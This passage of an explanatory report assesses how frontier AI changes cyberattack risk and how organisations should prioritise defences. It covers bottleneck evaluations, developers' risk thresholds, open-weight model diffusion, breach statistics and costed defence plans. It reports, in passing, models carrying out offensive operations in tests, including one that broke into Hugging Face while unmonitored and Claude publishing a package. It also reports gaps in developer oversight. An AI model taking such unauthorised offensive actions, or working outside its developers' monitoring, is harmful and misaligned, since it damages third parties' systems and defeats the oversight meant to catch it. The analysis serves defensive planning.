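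Rare catastrophes are even harder to include. An attack with a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and $1 trillion of damage would add $1 billion to the expected loss, as much as all the hard attacks in the example. There would be a 98% chance of no such attack in 20 years, so nobody could tell from incident records whether the true chance was one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body of large AI developers, suggests studying past disasters such as the NotPetya malware, surveying experts and writing detailed scenarios. These methods are good for describing what could happen but give only a rough guess of how likely it is.

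### Finding the expensive stages

Nobody has reliable figures for all the factors in the sum, but it is easier to work out which ones a new model is likely to change. Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The method looks for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that are hardest for the attacker because they take so much time, effort or knowledge. The paper argues that the main danger of advanced AI is that it could drastically reduce these demands.

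An invented example shows why it matters which stage AI speeds up. Suppose an expert needs 400 hours for an operation: 20 to study the target, 300 to find and exploit a flaw, 60 to move through the network and 20 to remove the data. An AI that makes the first stage ten times faster saves 18 hours, less than 5% of the work. One that makes the second stage ten times faster saves 270 hours, so the expert could attempt about three times as many operations a year. Moving through the network would then take almost half of the remaining 130 hours, and further help would save the most time there.

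Hours saved are a poor measure of how much AI helps a beginner, who may be unable to find a flaw however long he spends on it. An AI that can find one lets him carry out an attack he otherwise could not. Making stages faster lets existing attackers make more attempts, while removing a barrier increases the number of capable attackers.

Rodriguez and colleagues started from more than 12,000 recorded cases in which people used or tried to use AI in cyberattacks. With these cases, a public list of major incidents and investigators' accounts of real breaches, they chose seven typical attack patterns:

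- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system so that nobody can use it
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit

"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" identifies the bottlenecks in attacks from timelines of past breaches and expert estimates of each stage's relative cost. It then tests an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges that require the skills needed at those bottlenecks. The paper compares this method to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods. Here the basket contains attacks, and a model that makes them much cheaper is more dangerous.

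The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including only one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time at operational security, which includes avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible, but only about 6% of the time at exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly gave attackers more speed and scale. The scores of the 2026 models show that the exploitation result is far out of date. The operational security result comes from a small number of challenges, but it deserves more attention because most later tests still leave out defenders who might notice an intruder.

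The framework is also weak for judging what AI does for beginners, because the AI misuse data that Rodriguez and colleagues describe come from the activity of known, organised hacking groups in more than 20 countries. A novice may get stuck at a different stage from the one that delays a government team. RAND's novices, for instance, got the most help from chatbots on the first questions of each attack, which would hardly slow an experienced team.

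Others have since adopted parts of this approach. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at five tasks: planning an attack, finding a new zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining more access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target on its own. This is simpler than estimating how much easier each stage becomes, but the Forum says nobody yet knows which combination of results should count as proof of danger.

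*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses a distinction from Google's work between AI that helps a person attack and AI that carries out the whole attack. It tests fully automated attacks in 32 simulated environments, which is a sensible choice. But it tests assistance with capture-the-flag tasks that agents attempt by themselves, and these can't measure how much AI helps a person.

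### What the companies' thresholds cover

AI developers also have to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protections. The large companies do this with thresholds, which describe an ability or outcome that would trigger extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum collected the wordings in force in January 2026, which are shortened here.

| Company | What crosses the threshold | Mentions a less skilled user | Mentions zero-days or hardened targets |
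|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | No | Hardened targets |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Producing zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | No | Both |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | No | Zero-days, as an example |
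| Google DeepMind | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No | Neither |
| Meta | Automatically taking over a well-protected company network, exploiting zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them, or causing widespread damage through fraud | No | Both |
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Yes | Zero-days |

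Companies were still using some of these wordings later in the year. Meta applied its first two wordings in May, and OpenAI applied "Critical" to GPT-6 Astra in September.

The Forum describes a consensus around two dangers: AI that helps non-experts and AI that attacks without human involvement. The wordings in the table fit the second much better, since only Amazon's mentions the user's skill. A threshold for automation covers beginners indirectly, because a model that needs no guidance is as useful to a beginner as to an expert. It would still miss a model that teaches and corrects novices well but can't complete an attack alone.

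Amazon's threshold is unclear about how skilled the person using the model is assumed to be. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, define it at one point as enabling a "non-expert" to find and exploit valuable flaws, but later conclude that the model would not enable "moderately skilled actors" to do so. Amazon's framework gives someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security as an example of a moderately skilled person. A model could easily help a person like that without helping a complete beginner, so it could cross one version of the threshold but not the other. Nova 2.0 Lite was not strong enough to meet either version, so the difference did not affect its result.

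Most of the thresholds also leave out easy attacks carried out in large numbers. A model might be unable to find a zero-day or get into a well-protected network, but still be able to test leaked passwords, read the files they unlock and pick out the valuable ones for a few dollars per company. Such a model would not meet the descriptions from Amazon or Anthropic, or Meta's first two. It might meet OpenAI's "High" threshold, which mentions bottlenecks to scaling, but OpenAI's examples concern hardened targets and the discovery of vulnerabilities. Google's threshold could cover the model because it depends on the added harm, not the technique. But to apply that threshold, Google has to estimate something like the expected-loss sum, and the numbers in it are uncertain.

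Company frameworks pay even less attention to skilled attackers. The Forum notes that they generally have no thresholds for what AI adds to highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft is an exception, since its highest risk level includes helping an expert attack hardened targets in new ways. A model that completed 30 of the 32 steps of an attack and needed a specialist for the other two would not meet Meta's description of an automated takeover, even though a government team could supply those two steps with little difficulty.

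The tests for a threshold can also be too weak to show that a model has crossed it. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how the company tested a small coding model before releasing its weights. One outcome it checked for was the takeover of a well-protected company network, but the tests included no such network, and each attempt lasted at most 15 minutes. The model took over none of ten practice machines even with hints, so Meta was very probably right that it fell short of the threshold, but a stronger model would need a much better test.

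Meta also compared the model with other open-weight models and concluded that releasing it would add little risk. This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but it means the standard changes whenever another company releases a stronger model. Once a very capable open-weight model exists, a developer could use the same argument to justify releasing any model that is no more capable.

A model that reaches even the highest risk threshold can still be released to the public under stricter conditions. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might be "Critical", the highest level. OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September and released the model widely two days later, with stronger protections against harmful cyber use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to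 Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its limits on the model to hinder some legitimate defensive work too.

OpenAI was also revising the rules themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI said it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, and a threshold is of little use if the company doesn't suspect that a model is near it.

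### How access changes the number of attackers

A very capable model that only its developer's staff can use adds few attackers, unless somebody steals it or it escapes from a test. The number of attackers grows when the developer sells access, and can grow much more when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban users and withdraw the model. These safeguards are imperfect, but they make misuse harder. Axios reports that OpenAI ran retrospective tests after the Hugging Face incident and concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this control, because users can remove any remaining safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

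Suppose, as another invented example, that 20,000 people want to break into companies and could manage an agent, and that the safeguards on a leading commercial model stop 95% of them, leaving 1,000 attackers. If someone then releases an equally capable open-weight model, all 20,000 can attack, even though the best available AI has not improved. The number of attackers may therefore depend more on when an ability becomes freely downloadable than on when it first appears.

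In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models performed like leading commercial models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. The 4-month figure comes from single tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 only got as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI considers the network evidence weaker because it tested fewer networks than single tasks.

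Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. These are AISI's figures from July, based on the developers' advertised prices.

| | Cost of a 100-million-token run on a simulated network |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

With $5,000, an operator could pay for about 58 runs with either Claude model or about 4,200 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been a leading model for cyber tasks. Thousands of cheap runs help little if the model gets stuck at the same place every time. The savings are more useful on tasks that the cheaper model can do reliably. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

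The delay also differs between skills. NIST found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could not use any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench to take full control of the target, while the most capable models did so with 20 on average. An attacker who needed a new browser exploit would have gained little from Kimi K3.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a much bigger concern. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model matched a Claude model from June on three simulated networks with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, four and five months after the Claude model. AISI had warned in July that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that the best commercial models made in the spring, but Kimi K3.1 Pro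 evidently repeated much of it within months.

The counts behind this comparison are small. On one network, Kimi completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version. These results are good evidence that the two models are roughly similar, but not that Kimi is better. Neither completed Zero Energy, the network that two OpenAI models had taken over in every completed run.

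Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42 and that the model refused none of AISI's tasks. If the $42 covers only the successful runs, and failed runs cost as much, an operator who succeeds three times in ten would pay about $140 per success. That is trivial next to the damage a network takeover can do to a company, so the price of the AI would deter few attackers.

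Having the weights isn't enough to run the model at home. An earlier Kimi model had a trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. Most criminals would have to rent powerful machines or use a company that hosts the model, and that company could choose to monitor its customers. Such monitoring is a weaker barrier than a developer's own safeguards, because customers can switch to another host.

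If the delay stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough because it relies on only a few past releases, but it gives defenders a better idea of how long they have than assuming that Astra's abilities will remain behind OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief "defender's window."

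### More novices or stronger experts

People who study these risks disagree about whether the greater danger is many new, unskilled attackers or a few experts made more effective. The Frontier Model Forum leaves the question open, suggesting that skilled groups may get less immediate value from AI and may pay more attention to international norms, but could also do great harm.

The main argument for worrying about novices is how many of them there could be. The world has few expert attackers, and training another one takes years, while a good agent could make thousands of people capable within months. Schneier also argues that these people will have skipped the long training that teaches professional restraint. They may also be harder to deter, because beginners often don't know how investigators could find them. They will mostly attack organisations that have relied on being too unimportant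 to attack.

One reason to worry about experts is that they can do more damage, because they know which systems matter, how to stay hidden and how to turn access into money or political advantage. Agents can't yet reliably provide all of that knowledge to someone who doesn't know to ask for it. Experts are also short of time, and agents save them time. If each expert attacker in the invented example could make 12 attempts a year instead of 4, the expected loss would rise by $2 billion even with no new attackers.

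The Forum's two reasons for worrying less about experts are not very convincing. In the controlled study by Yu and colleagues, professional testers gained a great deal from an AI agent, so skilled people can benefit greatly from AI. Respect for international norms might restrain some governments but is unlikely to restrain a gang that steals data for ransom.

In the invented figures, experts cause more of the total damage because a successful hard attack does 400 times as much damage as an easy one. If it did only 20 times as much, hard attacks would cost $50 million a year in total, half as much as easy ones. The comparison therefore depends heavily on this ratio, which nobody has measured well and which may differ between countries and industries.

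Experts probably remain the greater financial danger for now, because in recorded attacks beginners using agents could break in but often didn't know what to do next. That could change quickly if agents become good at the later stages of an attack. Ten thousand novices could then potentially do what experts do, and the distinction between the two groups would matter much less.

A total in dollars also doesn't show who bears the losses. A large company can usually survive a $20 million loss, while a $50,000 loss may close a small shop. A government that wanted to prevent as many bankruptcies as possible could reasonably focus on attacks by novices first, even if experts caused ten times as much damage in total.

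## Which defences the range puts first

An organisation can decide which weaknesses to fix first, even though it can't control whether a novice or an expert attacks it. Records of past breaches are a good place to start because they show which weaknesses intruders used.

### How breaches begin and how long repairs take

Verizon, an American telecoms company, combines breach records from many organisations in its annual Data Breach Investigations Report. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploiting vulnerabilities overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19-year history. Such exploits accounted for 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

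Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that Google's incident-response business investigated during 2025. Exploits were the most common way into these systems too, at 32%. According to SecurityWeek, the next most common were voice phishing (11%), in which the intruder talks someone into helping over the telephone; access left over from an earlier compromise (10%); stolen credentials (9%); and email phishing (6%).

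Exploits have led Mandiant's list for six years, while credentials led Verizon's until now. The two companies probably see different attacks, since an organisation is more likely to call in Mandiant after a serious intrusion. Both figures include zero-days, so faster patching could not have prevented all of these breaches. Even where a patch would have blocked the exploit, some intruders would have tried a password instead.

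AI had little to do with these numbers. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to slow patching than to AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) likewise does not regard 2025 as the year breaches became the direct result of AI. The figures therefore show which weaknesses organisations had when capable agents arrived.

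Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix a vulnerability that attackers were known to be exploiting, up from 32 days the year before, according to Hive Security (2026). They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of such vulnerabilities, down from 38%. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical vulnerabilities. If organisations face 50% more flaws and each stays open about a third longer, the number open at any moment roughly doubles.

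Prompt patching can protect against most exploited vulnerabilities even if the average attack begins before a fix exists. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) cites a Mandiant estimate that the average time to exploit a vulnerability was minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the fix or public disclosure. A few very early attacks can pull that average down a long way. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that researchers and software makers disclosed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, that attackers newly exploited about 400 of them, and that only about 40 of those were zero-days at first use. If attackers began using those 40 flaws 250 days before a fix existed, and the other 360 flaws 20 days after one, the average would be exactly minus seven days, but prompt patching would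 still have protected people against 90% of the flaws.

### Closing the ways in

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app, so a leaked password alone isn't enough to get into an account. A passkey replaces the password with a secret that stays on the user's device. The website sends a random challenge, and the device uses the secret to produce a reply that only it could have made. The website never holds the secret, so thieves can't steal it there, and the device won't respond to a fake site at a different address. These methods would make most of the leaked passwords in the Uber story useless. They do less against a telephone caller who persuades the help desk to reset an employee's login.

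They also don't protect the keys that programs use to log in to other programs, because no person is present to give a second proof. An organisation has to search its code and configuration files for these keys and cancel any it finds. Deleting a key from the code is not enough, because older copies may still contain it and it works until someone cancels it. Keys that expire after an hour are safer, because a thief has little time to use them.

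Configuration checks compare each system's settings with a secure standard and report the differences. An organisation has to repeat these checks, because staff change settings to solve a problem and forget to change them back. It should also scan its own systems from the internet, as an intruder would, to find services that nobody remembers exposing. Even the specialists who built Zero Energy left a mistake in it, so an ordinary firm should expect to find mistakes in its own systems.

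A service that nobody outside the organisation needs is safest with no connection to the internet. An intruder on the internet can't directly attack a service they can't reach, even with a zero-day, so removing exposure is one of the few measures that help against every kind of flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests moving many systems behind a company login or a private network connection, so that outsiders can reach only one well-maintained entry point instead of many neglected ones. Mandiant reports that attackers exploit zero-days in these devices at the edge of a network, so the entry point needs the most careful maintenance of all.

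About 400 of 40,000 disclosed vulnerabilities were newly exploited in a year, so it has made sense to patch first the flaws that attackers already use and the systems that face the internet. AI will probably make a list of recently exploited flaws a poorer guide to which ones attackers will use next, though it will still matter whether a machine faces the internet. Attackers ignored most flaws partly because writing exploits took skilled labour, but GPT-5.5 wrote them for roughly $260 each on a benchmark.

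Installing every update immediately is also risky, because a faulty update can stop a business and an attacker can publish malicious software that looks like an update. A short delay would have protected the systems that ran the package Claude published during Anthropic's tests. The sensible compromise is to install fixes from established software makers automatically but hold back new packages from public registries until somebody has examined them.

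### Limiting the damage from a zero-day

A fix can't stop an attack that begins before the fix exists. New Zealand's NCSC, a separate agency from the British one, tells organisations to assume that an intruder will get in, so they need defences that still work after that happens.

Segmentation divides a network into parts and blocks most traffic between them. In an undivided network of 100 machines, an intruder who takes over one laptop can try to attack the other 99. If the owner splits the network into ten parts of ten, the intruder can reach only nine others without getting through a guarded connection. Least privilege limits accounts in a similar way, giving each one only the permissions its user needs. For example, an intruder who steals a receptionist's account can't use it to open the customer database if the receptionist has no access to that database.

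Both measures add steps to an attack, and longer attacks fail more often. This argument weakened when GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network in every run. Against an agent that capable, internal barriers mainly delay the attack and cause failed attempts that a defender can notice.

Monitoring software collects records of logins, connections and programs, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Its value depends on how quickly somebody acts on the alarm. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. If a similar attack began at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it would finish before 10 a.m. on Saturday, and a company that checked its alarms on Monday morning would be almost two days late. Mandiant's data suggest many companies are much later than that. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone discovered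 them, and a median of 122 days in espionage cases.

Recovery means restoring systems from copies that the intruder couldn't reach. An intruder may encrypt or erase a backup that is permanently connected to the network, and a backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work. Backups are very effective against sabotage and extortion by encryption, but they can't undo the theft of records.

The evidence for segmentation, multi-factor authentication and monitoring is less direct than the evidence for patching. The ordinary defences that Wang and colleagues turned on in ExploitGym stopped most of Mythos Preview's attacks, so layers of defence can protect software with unfixed flaws. But those layers were inside single programs, not between the parts of a company network. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, includes all three measures, and British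 and Singaporean agencies give similar advice. Their agreement is a good reason to adopt the measures, but it doesn't show how much each one helps.

### The case for basics first

After Mythos Preview completed its first full attack on a simulated network, AISI gave routine advice to install updates, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep logs. It pointed organisations to Cyber Essentials, which techUK describes as a government-backed certification scheme against the most common attacks. The scheme covers firewalls, secure settings, updates, user accounts and protection from malware. Sperisen and colleagues at RAND also urged organisations to patch known vulnerabilities.

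Attacks in the autumn of 2026 support this advice. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined free agent programs with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Yet the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The victims had evidently left familiar weaknesses unfixed.

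The NCSC (2024) reported that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Firms that apply for certificates are probably more careful to begin with, so certification may explain only part of that difference. Suppose that each year 5% of uncertified firms make a claim and 0.4% of certified firms do. If only 1% of the certified firms would have claimed without the scheme, it would have reduced their claims by 60%, which is still impressive for a set of basic precautions.

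The figure also predates agents that can carry out whole attacks, so it may now be too low or too high. Agents attack many small firms that criminals used to ignore, which makes the precautions more valuable, but they also get past precautions that would have made a human criminal look for an easier victim.

The strongest reason to begin with basic defences is that attackers don't need more advanced techniques while those defences are missing. If a company buys an expensive monitoring service but leaves a working password in its public code, the service may show the break-in but won't prevent it. In Anthropic's July disclosure, a weak password or an endpoint without a login was often all Claude needed.

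### Whether the basics still suffice

The NCSC took a noticeably more urgent tone on 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argues that AI's progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the post. The NCSC now considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. It says it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It also expects open models with comparable abilities to appear during 2027.

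The NCSC advises organisations to prioritise systems connected to the internet, then old systems that can no longer receive fixes, then the rest of the network. It wants internet-facing systems patched "within hours (rather than days)" and monitored continuously. If an old system faces the internet and its owner can't scan, patch or monitor it, the NCSC advises replacing or removing it, and assuming until then that someone may already have broken in.

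None of this advice is new, as the NCSC itself says. The main change is how quickly firms need to act on it. Cyber Essentials has long required firms to install critical fixes within 14 days, and whether that is fast enough depends on when a working exploit appears. The table shows how many days attackers could exploit a flaw before a firm fixed it.

| Time the firm takes to install the fix | If the exploit appears after 30 days | If it appears after 1 day |
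|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 13 days | 42 days |
| 14 days | None | 13 days |
| 1 day | None | None |

The one-day column is realistic for some software. Mythos Preview's slowest Windows kernel exploit took under six hours. So a firm that follows the 14-day rule, which used to be enough, is still far ahead of the typical organisation but may be vulnerable for almost two weeks after each serious disclosure.

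A large company can't realistically patch every system within hours, and the NCSC asks for that speed only on internet-facing systems. This is another reason to expose fewer systems to the internet. A team that couldn't patch 500 machines in a day might be able to patch the 20 that are exposed.

The NCSC also cautions that Zero Energy is not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". For one thing, no security team was defending the network. But Zero Energy followed many of the practices agencies recommend, so a company can no longer assume that following them will keep out the best agents. It also needs people who will respond when the agents get in.

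The NCSC's view has changed least on detection. In March 2026 it described AI attacks as noisy and fairly easy to detect, and in December it still thought attacks by the latest models would probably be detectable. But agents had become able to accomplish more before a defender reacted. In March, an organisation could reasonably expect a noisy agent to get stuck somewhere in the network. By December, a noisy agent might finish the whole attack overnight, and an alarm that nobody read until morning would help mainly with the investigation.

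### Finding and fixing flaws with AI first

Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws. According to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a joint post by AISI and the NCSC describes two further uses: detecting and investigating threats, and responding to them automatically. Defenders are already finding many flaws. Witts reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* that Paul Chichester of the NCSC said the British government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to discover. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*,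 adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it, and both steps are slow. Developers had fixed fewer than 1% of Project Glasswing's listed findings after almost five months. Some programmes that paid for bug reports have closed because they couldn't keep up, including the one for cURL, a data-transfer tool built into a huge number of other programs. The Center for Internet Security compares this to stagflation, with reports of flaws multiplying while the capacity to fix them stagnates.

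Attackers can also learn from each fix where the flaw was, so a burst of fixes endangers anyone who hasn't installed them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that nobody has noticed, and an AI helps its maker fix all of them in a month. A customer who installs the update is safe from those flaws, but if a customer waits 43 days, anyone with a good agent can use the fixes to find 100 ways to attack the old version. Maintainers can't avoid this by leaving the flaws alone, because attackers have agents that can find them too.

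The best time to find a flaw is before the software goes on sale, when no customer has to install a fix. AI review of new code could eventually reduce the problem, but it does nothing for the old programs that organisations already run. For these, the NCSC advises organisations to decide what they want to achieve before using AI on their systems. It warns that finding more flaws could make security worse if staff have no process for sorting and fixing them. A firm that already has 300 known flaws to fix would gain more from an agent that tests and installs updates than from one that finds 300 more flaws.

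Automatic response is harder to get right. In September, David Chismon of the NCSC argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. One likely reason is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose agent crashes a server loses a few dollars and can move on to another victim, but a hospital whose defensive agent wrongly disconnects a server may have to postpone operations. Defenders can begin by automating actions that are easy to undo, such as locking one employee's account until a person reviews it, and leave drastic actions to staff.

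### Two orders of work

The right order of defences depends on what an organisation has to lose, which it can estimate by calculating its expected loss. Suppose a furniture maker with 20 employees and an online shop has a 4% chance each year of a break-in through a password, 2% through a misconfiguration, 3% through a known vulnerability and 0.1% through a zero-day. If each break-in would cost $50,000, its expected loss is $4,550 a year.

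| Step, in order | Cost per year | Loss prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication on every account | $300 | $1,500 |
| Automatic updates and fewer exposed services | $600 | $1,500 |
| Tested backups | $400 | $620 |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | $10,000 | Less than $930 |

In this example, which uses invented figures, multi-factor authentication stops three-quarters of the password break-ins. Updating and removing services stop two-thirds of the attacks through known vulnerabilities and half of those through misconfigurations, and backups reduce the cost of the remaining break-ins by 40%. The first three steps are worth the money, but monitoring is not, because it costs more than ten times what the firm still stands to lose. The owner could do better by having a large provider host the shop and the email, since the provider can spread the cost of monitoring over thousands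 of customers.

A water company should take the basic steps too, but it needs more than those. In June 2026 Horne said that hostile states had launched 200 attacks on British infrastructure in five months, and that he expected attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 (Computer Weekly, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, 2026). States are also the attackers most likely to use a zero-day on a single victim.

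Much of the equipment that runs pumps and valves is old, and the company can't restart it whenever an update arrives. The company's first job is therefore to take that equipment off the internet and separate it from the office network. It should then secure the logins that staff and contractors use to maintain the equipment remotely, and after that quickly patch whatever is still exposed to the internet.

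Suppose that even after the basic defences are in place, there is a 1.5% chance each year that an intruder gets in through the office network, reaches the pumps and causes $50 million of damage. The expected loss is $750,000 a year. If separating the networks prevents 60% of this, it saves $450,000 a year and is worthwhile at a cost of $200,000. Monitoring that catches half of the remaining attacks in time saves another $150,000, so it is worthwhile at $100,000, ten times the price that was too high for the furniture maker.

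AISI's Cooling Tower range gives some support for separating the networks. The office part stopped the first version of Mythos Preview, but did not always stop a newer one. The water company therefore also has to plan for an intruder who gets through. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that the NCSC has called on operators of critical infrastructure to plan their responses to severe cyber threats. For a water company, this should include practising how to run the pumps by hand.
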